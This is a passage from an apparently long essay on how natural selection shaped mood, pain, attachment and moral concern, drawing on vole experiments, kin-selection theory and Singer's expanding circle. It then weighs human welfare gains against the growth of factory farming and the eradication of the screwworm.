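People can at least report whether they feel good or bad overall, and most say they feel good. *Why People Are in a Generally Good Mood* (Ed Diener and colleagues, 2015) reviewed evidence that people tend to be in a mildly positive mood when nothing much is happening. This was true in almost every country, including among people living in very difficult conditions. An earlier review, *The Pursuit of Happiness* (David Myers and Diener, 1996), combined 916 surveys of 1.1 million people in 45 countries.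 The average answer, converted to a scale from 0 to 10, was 6.75.

Gallup's *State of the World's Emotional Health* (2025) gives more recent figures. In 2024 the polling company interviewed about 145,000 people aged 15 and over in 144 countries and asked what they had felt during much of the previous day. About 73% reported enjoyment, and the same share said they had smiled or laughed a lot. About 39% reported a lot of worry, 37% stress, 32% physical pain and 26% sadness.

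These answers suggest that good feelings are more common than bad ones in human adults, but they don't measure the balance between them. The same person can enjoy a day and worry through much of it, and Gallup counts mild pain and agony the same. An average of 6.75 also doesn't mean that people are 1.75 points above neutral, because nobody has established that 5 on a satisfaction scale corresponds to neutral experience.

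Diener and colleagues think selection favoured good moods because they make people more sociable, healthier and more likely to plan, create and find mates. This is close to Darwin's argument that pleasure stimulates an animal to act. The explanation is plausible for people and perhaps for other social mammals, but less so for animals like cod, which don't form friendships and plan little.

Humans are also unusual in ways that should improve their average mood. A woman normally has one baby at a time, and Ng calls humans a "lucky species" that seems to enjoy positive welfare. Today most children survive, and many people have heating, painkillers and reliable food. Surveys of adults also leave out everyone who died in childhood, who in many past societies made up nearly half of those born. Almost all cod die before adulthood, so a survey of adult cod would leave out a much larger share.

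By the argument about ending a task, selection may have favoured a baseline above zero in humans because people understand death and can bring it about, a reason that didn't apply to most other animals. If so, a generally good mood in humans is poor evidence of one in fish. Fish can't tell researchers how they feel, and as Groff and Ng note, much of the work on animal welfare studies preferences, which rank an animal's options without showing where zero lies.

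### Is prolonged pain selected against?

Darwin held that prolonged suffering weakens an animal, so selection works against such suffering. The evidence that people recover from misfortunes partly supports him. A person who stayed in despair for years after every loss would be bad at finding food or raising children. In Rayo and Becker's model, misery also fades because a person whose happiness is stuck at its lowest level can no longer feel the difference between a bad option and a worse one.

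Physical pain often behaves differently. Nesse and Schulkin describe how the body responds to repeated tissue damage by lowering the threshold for pain, which is useful if it makes an animal protect the damaged part. But they think this mechanism, which selection built, also leaves the body vulnerable to chronic pain that has no use.

A rough calculation shows when selection would remove chronic pain. Suppose 5% of animals develop it early enough to affect their breeding, and those that do have 20% fewer offspring. A gene that prevented the pain would increase average offspring by about 1%. With no drawbacks, the gene would spread. But if it also dulled the pain of fresh injuries, and its carriers had 2% fewer offspring as a result, the gene would disappear and the chronic pain would remain.

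Darwin was therefore right that selection acts against prolonged suffering, but such suffering can still be common. The pressure against it may be weak, as Gloor argues, and even strong pressure can fail to remove it if the gene that would eliminate chronic pain would also eliminate useful pain.

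## Which conditions produced love and concern for others?

Caring about another animal is harder to explain than enjoying food, because an animal that cares for another must often give up food, time or safety. Concern for strangers seems to have grown out of care for offspring in several steps, each of which needed conditions that many animals never met.

### Help for relatives

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton explained how selection can favour costly help. Close relatives often carry copies of the same gene, so a gene that makes an animal help its relatives can spread through their offspring as well as its own. In the simple form given in *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, Hamilton's rule is that selection favours a social behaviour if

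*rb* − *c* > 0

where *c* is the fitness cost to the helper, *b* is the fitness benefit to the recipient, and *r* is the genetic relatedness between them.

Suppose a bird gives up one chick of its own, and its help lets another bird raise three more. If the other bird is a full sister, *r* is 1/2, and the result is (1/2 × 3) − 1 = 0.5, so the helping gene spreads. If she is a cousin, *r* is 1/8, and the help would have to produce more than eight extra chicks for the gene to spread. If she is unrelated, *r* is zero, and no number of extra chicks would be enough.

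Long-tailed tits are small birds that often lose their nests to predators, and some of those that fail to breed go on to feed the chicks of relatives. Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, used data from a long-term field study to test whether this behaviour satisfies Hamilton's rule. Helpers were less likely to survive, but the gain to their relatives outweighed this loss. The rule also held in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, an experiment with evolving robots. Biologists still argue about how much the rule explains. As *The inclusive fitness controversy* points out, its most general form covers every case of natural selection, including those in which *r* is zero, so it may not explain any of them. The study of tits avoids this problem because it measured the losses and gains directly.

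Hamilton's rule explains why animals help their relatives, but it doesn't cover what they feel. A parent could satisfy the rule by caring for its young in response to their scent, without feeling any affection. In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin wrote that even starfish and spiders have parental affection, "or some feeling which replaces it", sensibly leaving open whether the feeling was affection.

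### Young that need a particular adult

A mammal that feeds her young for weeks or months can waste her milk on another mother's young, and a helpless infant that loses its mother will probably die. Both do better if they can recognise each other and want to stay close. A sea turtle gains nothing from knowing her young, because she buries her eggs and leaves. Darwin thought the pleasure animals take in company was probably an extension of the affection between mother and young. Where living together brought safety, he argued, the animals that enjoyed company most would best escape danger, and those that cared least for their companions would die in greater numbers.

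The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy thinks human sympathy also needed shared child-rearing. In *Mothers and Others* (2009), she points out that other great ape mothers carry their newborns almost constantly and rarely let anyone else hold them. In human foraging societies, fathers, grandmothers, older children and neighbours hold and feed a baby from early on. Hrdy estimates that a child needs about 13 million calories to reach independence, far more than a foraging mother could supply alone. An infant that depended on several people would benefit from working out who was well disposed towards it and appealing to them. Hrdy argues that our interest in what others think and feel began this way, before our ancestors had language or very large brains.

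Marmosets, which are small South American monkeys, also share infant care, although their brains are tiny compared with a chimpanzee's. Judith Burkart and colleagues tested this part of the idea in *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation* (2014). They gave 24 groups from 15 primate species, including humans, an apparatus that let an individual bring food within reach of the others but get none for itself. The best predictor of how often a species did this was how much members other than the mother helped with the young. This supports Hrdy fairly well, though 15 species is a small sample and some are closely related.

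Hrdy notes that human and marmoset mothers, who rely on others to help raise their young, are more likely than most other primate mothers to abandon a newborn when they lack that help. This reliance seems to have brought in more carers but also made a mother's own commitment more conditional.

### Voles and the bond between mates

Mates are usually unrelated, so Hamilton's rule doesn't directly apply to them, but they share a genetic interest in their children, which gives them a reason to cooperate. *Inclusive fitness for in-laws* extends the same reasoning to relatives by marriage. Most of what is known about how mates become attached comes from research on voles.

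Prairie voles are small North American rodents that form lasting pairs and raise their young together. Meadow voles look similar but live alone and mate with several partners. Researchers compare the two species with a partner-preference test. A vole that has lived with a mate can spend three hours near that mate, near a stranger of the opposite sex or alone, and researchers record how long it huddles with each animal. According to *Vasopressinergic Neurocircuitry Regulating Social Attachment in a Monogamous Species*, a male prairie vole prefers his partner after 24 hours together. The preference lasts through at least two weeks of separation but is weaker after four. The full bond also includes aggression towards strangers and, as *Effects of oxytocin receptor agonism on acquisition and expression of pair bonding* notes, a high level of distress at separation.

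Prairie voles have many more receptors for the hormone vasopressin in the ventral pallidum, part of the brain's reward system, than meadow voles do. In *Enhanced partner preference in a promiscuous species* (2004), Lim, Wang and colleagues used a virus to deliver the prairie vole's receptor gene to that region in male meadow voles. This roughly tripled the number of receptors, to about the level found in prairie voles. All 11 treated males then huddled more with their partner than with a stranger, compared with 12 of 20 control males, which is close to chance. If each treated male had been equally likely to prefer either female, all 11 would have preferred the partner in only about one in 2,000 such experiments.

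The treated males spent no more time with strangers than the controls did, so the treatment had not made them friendlier in general. Lim and colleagues then gave the voles a drug that blocks one kind of receptor for dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward, and their preference for their partner disappeared. They suggest that the extra receptors connected the reward of mating with the scent of a particular female. The treated males approached pups sooner, but did not retrieve or groom them more. Bonding with a mate and caring for young therefore seem to depend on partly separate circuits, and selection could produce either without the other.

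Prairie voles can bond without the receptor for another hormone, oxytocin, which biologists had thought was just as important. In *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023) removed the receptor by editing its gene in three separate lines of voles. Males and females in all three lines still preferred their partners. Parents without the receptor still cared for their young, although the mothers weaned fewer and lighter pups, probably because they released less milk. The earlier view came from studies in which drugs that block the receptor stopped prairie voles from bonding. Those drugs may have affected other receptors too, or voles that lack the receptor from conception may develop some other way of bonding.

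The receptor does affect how the bond begins. In *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding*, Long, Hoglen and colleagues (2026) recorded activity in another part of the reward system as edited voles met and bonded. Females without the receptor were less interested than normal females in an unfamiliar male, though their interest grew over the following days. Males without it were more interested than normal males in an unfamiliar female, and none struck at her, whereas some normal males did.

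These experiments suggest that attachment evolves easily in a brain that already learns from reward and can recognise individuals. Changing where one gene is active can largely produce it, and losing a different gene that seemed essential doesn't prevent it. The experiments can't show how hard it was for such a brain to evolve, because both species inherited theirs. Huddling is also a limited measure of love.

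### Comforting a companion

An animal can prefer its partner's company without caring about its partner's distress, so researchers tested whether prairie voles respond to a companion's distress. They separated pairs of companions and gave one vole five light electric shocks over 24 minutes, out of the other's sight. When the pair met again, the unharmed vole groomed its companion sooner and for longer than after an ordinary separation. The grooming seems to have calmed the shocked voles, which suggests that attachment can shorten fear as well as expose an animal to grief. Stressed voles that rested alone for five minutes after the separation were still unusually anxious in a later test, while those that spent the five minutes with their companion behaved like voles that had never been shocked.

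When a clear barrier with holes in it kept the two voles apart, the unharmed vole's stress hormones rose to closely match its companion's. They didn't rise when there was no barrier. Grooming may therefore relieve the vole that does it as well as its companion, which raises an old question about whether sympathy is really a way of ending one's own discomfort.

Adam Smith argued that seeing another person in pain revives memories of our own pain, and that we help partly to escape them. Darwin objected that seeing anyone suffer should revive the same memories, so this can't explain why we feel so much more sympathy for people we love than for others. The behavior of prairie voles fits Darwin's view. They comforted mates, siblings and long-term cagemates, related or not, but gave no extra comfort to a stressed stranger. Meadow voles gave no extra comfort even to companions.

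Voles can also learn new ways to help. In *Helping behavior in prairie voles*, Kitano, Yamagishi and colleagues (2022) found that prairie voles learned to open a door for a companion soaked in water, and got faster with practice. They did not get faster when the companion was dry, so a wish for company is probably not the whole explanation.

Voles stopped comforting each other when researchers blocked oxytocin receptors in one small region of the brain, and the corresponding region in people is active when they empathise. There is reason for caution about this result, because similar drugs had also seemed to show that voles need the receptor to bond, but Berendzen and colleagues found that voles born without it still do.

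Observers have also reported comforting in apes, dogs, crows and elephants, and *Dorsal raphe nucleus to anterior cingulate cortex 5-HTergic neural circuit modulates consolation* adds rats and mandarin voles. The paper places comforting at the middle level of a scheme by the primatologist Frans de Waal, above catching another's emotion and below working out what the other needs. Comforting can't require much intelligence, since prairie voles do it. Most macaques don't seem to, even though they are clever and highly social monkeys.

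### How often pair bonds evolved

Attachment between mates appears to have evolved more than once, which makes it less likely to have been a fluke. *Medial amygdala ERα expression influences monogamous behaviour of male prairie voles* cites estimates that social monogamy evolved independently at least 61 times in mammals, including at least 20 times in rodents and six times in primates. According to *What's in a Moment*, monogamy is the main breeding arrangement in about 90% of bird species, but in only 4–5% of mammals and about 15% of primates. It also occurs in some insects, lizards and fish.

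Lasting bonds are more common in birds than in mammals because a male bird can keep eggs warm and bring food to the chicks. A male mammal can't carry the pregnancy or produce milk, so he often leaves more offspring by looking for another female. How common lasting bonds are therefore depends partly on bodily traits unrelated to intelligence or kindness.

Biologists disagree about what made some male mammals stay with one female. According to the University of Cambridge, the zoologists Dieter Lukas and Tim Clutton-Brock concluded that monogamy evolved where females lived apart and a male could not defend more than one of them. The New York Times (2013) reported that the anthropologist Kit Opie concluded instead, in a study published at the same time, that male primates stayed mainly to stop rivals from killing their infants. In both accounts, males first stayed for reasons other than the young's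 need for care from a second parent.

Counts of monogamous species also overstate how common attachment is. *What makes a pair bond in a Neotropical primate* distinguishes living in pairs from having a bond. Male and female maned wolves, for instance, share a territory but seldom interact. Some of the 61 origins of monogamy may therefore have produced pairs that live together without a bond.

Even so, these separate origins are some of the best evidence that attachment is not peculiar to human ancestry, and no observation selection effect explains them. But they are not fully independent. Berendzen and colleagues note that complex social systems in very different animals have repeatedly used oxytocin, vasopressin and closely related hormones. These hormones existed before attachment evolved, just as light-sensitive proteins existed before eyes.

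### Exchange between unrelated individuals

The biologist Robert Trivers explained in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971) how selection can favour help between unrelated individuals who have no children together. In his example, a drowning man has a one in two chance of dying if nobody tries to save him. If somebody tries, there is a one in 20 chance that both drown, and otherwise both survive. A rescuer who will never need help gains nothing. But if the two men later change places, each has exchanged a one in two risk of death for two risks of one in 20, or about one in ten altogether.

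The man who was saved may not return the favour. Suppose that whenever two animals meet, each can give up 1 point to give the other 3, and that an animal stops helping a partner who has cheated. Two helpers each gain 2 points every time they meet, while a cheat gains 3 once and nothing afterwards. If *w* is the chance that they will meet again after each encounter, helping brings in 2/(1 − *w*) points on average, which is more than 3 whenever *w* is above 1/3. If *w* is 0.9, a helper can expect 20. Reciprocal altruism therefore needs long lives, stable groups and the ability to recognise individuals and remember what they did.

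Because language lets people gossip, helping someone can be worthwhile even if the two never meet again and the favour is never returned. Someone who is generous to a traveller may gain a good name at home, while someone who cheats one neighbour may lose the help of all the others.

An agent could follow all these rules by calculation without liking anyone, like the aliens Yudkowsky and Soares imagine. Trivers thought that humans are guided by feelings instead. We like people who are generous to us, feel gratitude in proportion to what the helper gave up, feel guilty when we cheat and become angry when others do. This is plausible, because our ancestors had feelings long before they could do arithmetic. But exchange gives nobody a reason to help those who can't repay and whose opinion doesn't matter, such as hens or the infants of a distant enemy.

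### Generosity and war

Darwin suggested that communities with the most sympathetic members "would flourish best, and rear the greatest number of offspring". But selfish members of such a community can enjoy the benefits without making the sacrifices. Competition between groups can outweigh this advantage if it is fierce enough. Suppose one group has 80 generous members and 20 selfish ones, and a neighbouring group has 20 generous members and 80 selfish ones. The first group wins a war and takes over all the land. Its selfish members then leave two offspring each, and its generous members only 1.9. The generous share of that group falls from 80% to 79%, but the generous share of the whole population rises from 50% to 79% because the other group is gone.

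The economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles simulated a more detailed version in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007). Each simulated person was either an altruist, who made sacrifices to benefit the group, or not. Each was also either tolerant, and so able to gain from dealings with other groups, or parochial, meaning hostile to outsiders. Parochial altruists fought for their group. Groups with more fighters tended to win, and the winners' descendants replaced many of the losers.

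Altruism and hostility to other groups each put individuals at a disadvantage, and neither trait would have done well alone. But the two could spread together because groups that had both could win wars. In simulations over thousands of generations, populations tended to settle into one of two conditions. In one, most people were generous to their own group and hostile to others, and wars were frequent. In the other, most people were tolerant and selfish, and groups traded in peace. People who were both generous and tolerant never became common for long.

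The simulation shows that this process could have happened. Whether it did depends on how often early human groups fought and how completely the winners replaced the losers, and archaeologists disagree about both. People do combine warmth toward their own group with hostility toward others. Darwin collected examples of people who would die for a member of their own tribe but saw nothing wrong in robbing or killing a member of another. If Choi and Bowles are right, warmth within groups spread through conflict between them, and concern for outsiders needs a separate explanation.

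### Concern for outsiders

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer accepts that altruism began among relatives and people who exchanged help, but argues that reasoning can extend it further. People who live together and can talk have to justify their actions to one another, and they can't persuade others by appealing only to their own interests. A hunter who wants the largest share of the meat has to give a reason that others could accept, such as that whoever makes the kill should get the most. That reason applies equally to anyone else who makes a kill, so the hunter has started to treat his own interests as one set among many. He or a critic can then ask why the principle should apply only within their camp.

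Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, which may take people further than they meant to go when they stepped on. Counting helped people keep track of things, and its logic led them on to mathematics that had no survival value. He thinks moral concern expanded in a similar way, first to the whole tribe, then to all people and finally to every animal that can suffer. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) briefly describes later work in which Singer and the philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek argued that evolution undermines egoistic values but not universal benevolence. Selection would explain why people favour themselves whether or not they ought to, but equal concern for everyone has no obvious evolutionary advantage.

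If Singer is right, the argument from precedent becomes considerably stronger, because any social creature that had to justify itself to others might come to care about strangers. But every group could accept the principle that every group should look after its own, so a person can reason consistently and still stop short of concern for strangers. A person can also agree that a stranger's pain matters as much as their own and still do nothing to help. Darwin doubted that the social instincts alone would ever have led anyone to love an enemy. He thought people first had to cultivate and extend their sympathy with the help of reason, instruction and "the love or fear of God".

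Timing is also a problem for Singer's account. People have probably been able to reason about as well as we do for tens of thousands of years, and Aristotle, who reasoned better than most of us, defended slavery. Singer can reply that arguments accumulate slowly, with the help of writing, but this doesn't explain why concern for outsiders sometimes shrinks.

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell try to explain why moral concern grows and shrinks. They think that selection gave people a flexible moral psychology rather than a fixed hostility to outsiders. They compare it to the way some water fleas grow a protective helmet only if they detect chemical traces of predators during development. Buchanan and Powell argue that people similarly become suspicious and exclusive where they find signs that outsiders are dangerous, such as disease,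 raids or competition for scarce food, and that people who are safe and prosperous can extend their moral concern to strangers and animals.

This account predicts that moral progress is easy to reverse, and that false signs of danger would reverse it as well as real ones. It explains why propagandists so often compare a minority to rats or a disease. It also fits what happened in the United States after the attack on Pearl Harbor, which frightened Americans but did not make them worse at reasoning. The government interned about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry during the Second World War, most of them American citizens.

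However, safety and wealth don't produce concern by themselves. Eighteenth-century Britain was one of the richest countries in the world, and its ships carried enormous numbers of enslaved Africans across the Atlantic. The trade ended after decades of argument, much of it religious, and resistance by enslaved people. Security makes people more willing to listen to an argument for including others, but somebody still has to make the argument, and the listeners need some sympathy it can appeal to. These conditions are hard to combine, but concern would probably be widest where all three are present.

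### Clever bees and solitary octopuses

Darwin thought that any animal with strong social instincts would inevitably acquire a conscience if it became about as intelligent as a human. His reason was that social feelings last, while hunger, anger and other urges pass. His example was swallows, which sometimes leave on their autumn migration while they still have young in the nest. One observer who opened 36 nests late in the season found dead young in 12 of them. Once the urge to migrate had passed, Darwin thought, a swallow that could not stop picturing her chicks dying of cold and hunger would feel agonies of remorse.

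Darwin expected consciences to differ in what they approve of. If people lived under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried females would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. In real hives, workers drive out or kill the males, called drones, at the end of the season. A drone then has almost no chance of mating and would eat honey that the colony needs for the winter, so by Hamilton's rule a gene for getting rid of him loses very little.

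The philosopher Henry Sidgwick replied that a superior bee would surely "aspire to a milder solution" to the problem of too many mouths. His reply is close to Singer's later view, since it assumes that a creature able to reason would come to see what was wrong with killing its brothers. Darwin was unconvinced. He said that many human societies had solved the same problem by killing infant girls, among other methods. This is a good argument against the idea that intelligence quickly softens an inherited duty. But people almost everywhere later came to condemn infanticide, and contraception gave them a milder solution. Intelligent bees might also change their practice if they had enough food to keep some of their brothers alive through the winter.

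Honeybees show that an elaborate social life does not require concern for individuals. Thomas Huxley, Darwin's friend and defender, wrote of the hive in *Evolution and Ethics and Other Essays* that "Each bee has its duty and none has any rights". Honeybees recognise members of their colony mainly by a common scent. A worker will die defending the hive, but nobody has found that she misses a particular sister. Social mammals can be callous too. Darwin called it "almost the blackest fact in natural history" that herds sometimes expel a wounded member or gore it to death, although they may do this to avoid attracting predators.

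Octopuses are clever but solitary. An octopus mother usually dies around the time her eggs hatch, so the young grow up without a parent, and most octopuses have no companions with whom to exchange favours. If they form no attachments, as seems likely, then intelligence can evolve without love when it develops mainly for hunting and hiding.

Chimpanzees are intelligent and social. They form lasting friendships, comfort one another after fights and sometimes kill members of neighbouring groups. Intelligence and social living together seem to be enough to produce attachment and sympathy within a group. Only humans show any clear sign of concern for strangers as a matter of principle, and they had little of it for most of history.

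### The conditions and the evidence for them

The evidence is strongest for the conditions behind the earliest steps:

- Relatives live close enough to help one another. The evidence that this favours costly help is strong, and comes from theory, field studies and experiments. It has little bearing on whether the helper feels anything.
- The young need long care from particular adults. There is strong evidence that this favours parental care, and good evidence that it favours attachment, since lasting bonds are common where parents and young must stay together.
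- The brain can recognise individuals and connect them with reward. In voles the evidence is strong and experimental, but outside mammals it is much thinner.
- Several adults share the work of raising a child. The evidence that this increased sympathy is moderate. It rests mainly on comparisons between a small number of primate species.
- Individuals meet repeatedly and remember how others behaved. The theory is sound, and people plainly keep track of favours. The evidence that this produced friendship, rather than just careful exchange, is moderate.
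- Groups compete violently. The evidence that this spread generosity within groups is weak, because it depends on simulations and on uncertain estimates of ancient warfare.
- People can reason together in language. This was probably necessary for concern about all strangers and other species, but only one species has both, so the evidence is suggestive at best.
- People are safe and fairly prosperous. There is moderate historical evidence that fear narrows concern, and weaker evidence that security widens it.

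## Has moral concern reduced suffering so far?

Over the past two centuries, people in much of the world became safer and richer, and Buchanan and Powell expect moral concern to widen under these conditions. If evolution's best product is a being that reduces suffering, we should see some reduction by now. Human suffering has been reduced to some extent, though moral concern was often a small part of the cause, and the record for other animals is much worse.

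### Gains for people

Before the 1840s surgeons operated on patients who were awake. The novelist Fanny Burney, who had a breast removed in 1811, wrote that she screamed throughout the cutting. In October 1846 the dentist William Morton gave ether to a patient at Massachusetts General Hospital, and within months surgeons were using it in Europe. Self-interest and chemistry explain most of the spread of anaesthesia. Morton wanted to sell painless dentistry and tried to patent ether under another name. Patients wanted relief for themselves, and surgeons found that they could work more slowly and attempt more. The chemist Humphry Davy had suggested in 1800 that nitrous oxide might help in surgery, but hardly anyone tried it in the decades that followed, even though surgeons presumably pitied their patients.

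Moral concern mattered more for patients who couldn't ask for pain relief. Into the 1980s, many hospitals gave newborn babies a drug to keep them still during surgery but little or nothing for the pain, because doctors feared the anaesthetic would harm them and doubted that they felt much. This changed after parents campaigned and after the paediatrician Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues reported in 1987 that premature babies given a strong painkiller during heart surgery had fewer complications.

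Child mortality has fallen even more. The United Nations estimates that the share of children who die before the age of five fell from about 9% around 1990 to about 4% in 2023, and that annual deaths fell from nearly 13 million to under 5 million. The decline came mostly from clean water, better food and medicine. The main motive was attachment, since parents everywhere try to keep their children alive. Concern for strangers also contributed, as when rich countries bought vaccines for poor ones. Vaccination saved an estimated 154 million lives in 50 years, according to a 2024 study led by the World Health Organization. The donors' concern did not have to be very strong, because a dose of measles vaccine costs little.

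The abolition of legal slavery is better evidence of strong moral concern. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to free most of the enslaved people in its empire. The United States abolished slavery in 1865, Brazil in 1888 and Mauritania, the last country to do so, in 1981. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain gave up slavery when Caribbean sugar was losing its economic importance, but Seymour Drescher and others later found that the slave trade was still profitable when Parliament banned it. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that suppressing the trade cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income a year for 60 years. Most countries now spend a far smaller share on foreign aid. Enslaved people also fought for their own freedom, most successfully in Haiti, and their revolts made slavery more expensive. Forced labour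 still exists, and the International Labour Organization and its partners estimated that 27.6 million people were subjected to it in 2021.

### Laws for animals

Animals can't vote, pay or organise a revolt, so laws that protect them probably owe more to moral concern than any of these other reforms do. Britain passed one of the first in 1822, against cruelty to cattle, horses and sheep. The European Union banned the barest cages for laying hens from 2012. A British law of 2022 recognises octopuses, crabs and lobsters as sentient, but it only requires ministers to consider their welfare and doesn't ban boiling lobsters alive.

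Such laws tend to be weakest where they would affect the most animals. The American law on humane slaughter, passed in 1958, leaves out chickens. World Animal Protection's *Factory Farming* (2025) reports that 74% of factory-farmed animals live in countries that have no law on slaughter or that allow slaughter without stunning. Compassion in World Farming's *The scale of fish farming exposed* (2023) reports that under 1% of farmed fish have any species-specific legal protection at slaughter. Both organisations are campaigning charities, but no one seriously disputes that fish mostly lack legal protection.

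### The growth of farming

While these laws were spreading, the number of animals on farms grew greatly. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses United Nations data, gives a total of 87.9 billion land animals slaughtered in 2024, 1.85% more than in 2023. The human population grew by 0.87% over the same period. The total has risen for 60 years, as Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year* shows, although growth has been slowing.

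Most of these animals are chickens. One steer provides more meat than a hundred chickens, so a person who switches from beef to chicken, perhaps out of concern for the climate, causes many more animals to be farmed.

Fish are even more numerous. Fishcount's *Updated farmed fish crustacean estimates* puts the number of farmed animals killed in 2022 at 133 billion fish (range 86 to 181 billion) and 630 billion crustaceans, such as shrimps, excluding those that died before slaughter. The number of fish rose ninefold between 1990 and 2019. More recent data are available only by weight. Farmed production of aquatic animals first exceeded 100 million tonnes in 2024, according to Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026). It has risen by 70 million tonnes since 2000, according to Lanka Business Online's *Asia drives global aquatic production to record high,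 powered by aquaculture expansion* (2026), so it has roughly tripled.

Most farmed animals live in intensive systems, where farmers confine large numbers of them indoors or in crowded tanks. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) puts the share at 74% of farmed land animals worldwide, 94% of all farmed animals worldwide when fish are included, and 99% of livestock in the United States. The global figures are uncertain. They come from *Global Farmed & Factory Farmed Animals Estimates* (Anthis and Anthis, 2019), which counts virtually all farmed fish as intensively farmed and warns that its figure for land animals relies on a source with an unclear method.

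Like evolution, competition between meat producers favors some traits over others largely regardless of the suffering they cause. A company whose birds grow faster on less feed can undercut its rivals whether or not the birds' legs hurt. Moral concern can restrain this process through laws and shoppers' choices, but so far it has not stopped meat production from growing.

### How the answer depends on the count

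Counting deaths exaggerates the importance of animals that live briefly. An American broiler chicken may live only 35 days, so a farm that kills ten of them a year, one after another, has about one alive at any time. If what matters is how long animals spend in bad conditions, the number alive is a better measure. Anthis and Anthis estimate that farms hold 31 billion land animals and between 39 and 216 billion fish at any time.

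Suppose that the average person's life is now 10 units of welfare a year better than it would have been in 1800. With 8 billion people alive, the gain is 80 billion units a year. Suppose also that a year on an intensive farm is 10 units worse than no experience at all, for an animal that feels as much as a person does. About 23 billion land animals live on such farms, and a middle estimate for fish is 111 billion. The result then depends on how much an animal's experience counts beside a person's (all figures are billions of units a year):

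| Weight of each animal | Gain to people | Loss to land animals | Loss to fish | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 0 | 0 | +80 |
| 0.01 | 80 | 2.3 | 11.1 | +66.6 |
| 0.1 | 80 | 23 | 111 | −54 |
| 1 | 80 | 230 | 1,110 | −1,260 |

The total reaches zero when each animal counts for about 6% as much as a person. If fish feel nothing, the figure is about 35%. In 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities published rough estimates of how intense other animals' experiences can be relative to ours, with middle values of about 0.33 for chickens and 0.06 for salmon. If the chicken value applied to all land animals and the salmon value to all fish, the losses would be 76 and 67, and the total would be −63. But the group's range for chickens runs from almost nothing to nearly 0.9, and both tens in this example are invented. Someone who thinks a fish farm is only mildly unpleasant could reach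 a positive total without disregarding fish.

The table leaves out wild animals. People have greatly reduced the numbers of many of them by clearing forests and fishing the seas, for reasons that had almost nothing to do with moral concern. This destruction may have prevented more suffering than all reforms combined if most wild animals have bad lives, as Horta believes, but it may be a further loss if Browning and Veit are right to be more hopeful about those lives.

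Moral concern may have reduced suffering even if humanity's total effect is large and negative. Factory farms came from intelligence, technology and a taste for meat, not from concern, and a species with the same abilities but no concern would presumably run worse ones. But natural selection produced human concern together with human appetites and inventiveness, so anyone who cites humans as a precedent for "a being who reduces suffering" has to count the effects of all these traits.

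### Violence that seems right to those who commit it

Moral feelings also cause some suffering directly. In *Virtuous Violence* (2014), the anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai argue that most people who hurt or kill others believe they are doing something right, or even obligatory. A father beats his son to teach him respect, a gang member avenges a friend, and a family kills a daughter to restore its honour. Fiske and Rai think such people are trying to create, protect or repair a relationship according to their culture's ideals. The book describes four kinds of motive: keeping a group united, upholding authority, getting even, and giving people what they deserve in proportion to what they did.

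In experiments published in 2017, Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham found that participants who saw victims as less than human were more willing to have them harmed for practical ends, such as money, but no more willing to have them harmed as a punishment. This only partly supports the common view that people become cruel when they stop seeing their victims as human. The result for punishment makes sense, because someone who wants a wrongdoer to suffer and to understand why has to see the wrongdoer as capable of both.

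Fiske and Rai rely heavily on histories, ethnographies and what violent people say about themselves, and people who have hurt someone have a reason to claim it was justified. Fiske and Rai also use "moral" more broadly than this reference uses "moral concern". The family that kills its daughter has a moral motive in their sense, but isn't acting out of care for her welfare. Care and moral motives of this kind can still work together, as when sympathy for the victims of an attack makes people want revenge on the attackers' whole nation.

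Natural selection never favoured pain for its own sake, but it produced creatures who sometimes want others to suffer, and who have designed tortures and imagined hells for that purpose. Creatures that come to care about others' welfare may try to worsen it as well as improve it.

### The screwworm

People have removed at least one severe natural harm, the New World screwworm, from most of a continent. This fly lays its eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals, including the navels of newborn calves. The maggots eat living flesh, and untreated animals can die.

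The American entomologist Edward Knipling worked out how to get rid of the screwworm. Workers breed flies in a factory, sterilise them with radiation and release them, and a wild female that mates with a sterile male has no young. Suppose there are a million wild males, the wild population would otherwise grow fivefold each generation, and nine million sterile males are released in each generation. In the first generation only a tenth of matings are fertile, so the number of wild males halves to 500,000. Sterile males now outnumber wild ones by 18 to 1, and over the next three generations the number of wild males falls to about 132,000, then 9,500, then 50. Unlike most pesticides, the method becomes more effective as the wild population shrinks.

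The programme cleared the southeastern United States of the fly between 1957 and 1959 (Skoda 2025). According to the National Agricultural Library's *Southwestern Ranchers Press for Action*, Texas cattle raisers then asked for the same, and Knipling replied that the Southwest would never be free of the fly until Mexico was. The country declared victory in 1966, but there were 95,000 cases in 1972. The United States and its partners eventually pushed the fly back to the border between Panama and Colombia.

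The campaign's motive was mainly money. Skoda puts the benefit to livestock farmers at $1.3 billion a year or more and calls the benefit to wildlife, pets and people "unknown but likely substantial". So nobody measured this second benefit, though it may have been the campaign's greatest effect on welfare. Upworthy Science's *When Are We Obligated To Edit Wild Creatures?* suggests that the campaign was one of the greatest triumphs for animal wellbeing, and adds that even animal rights activists have hardly heard of it.

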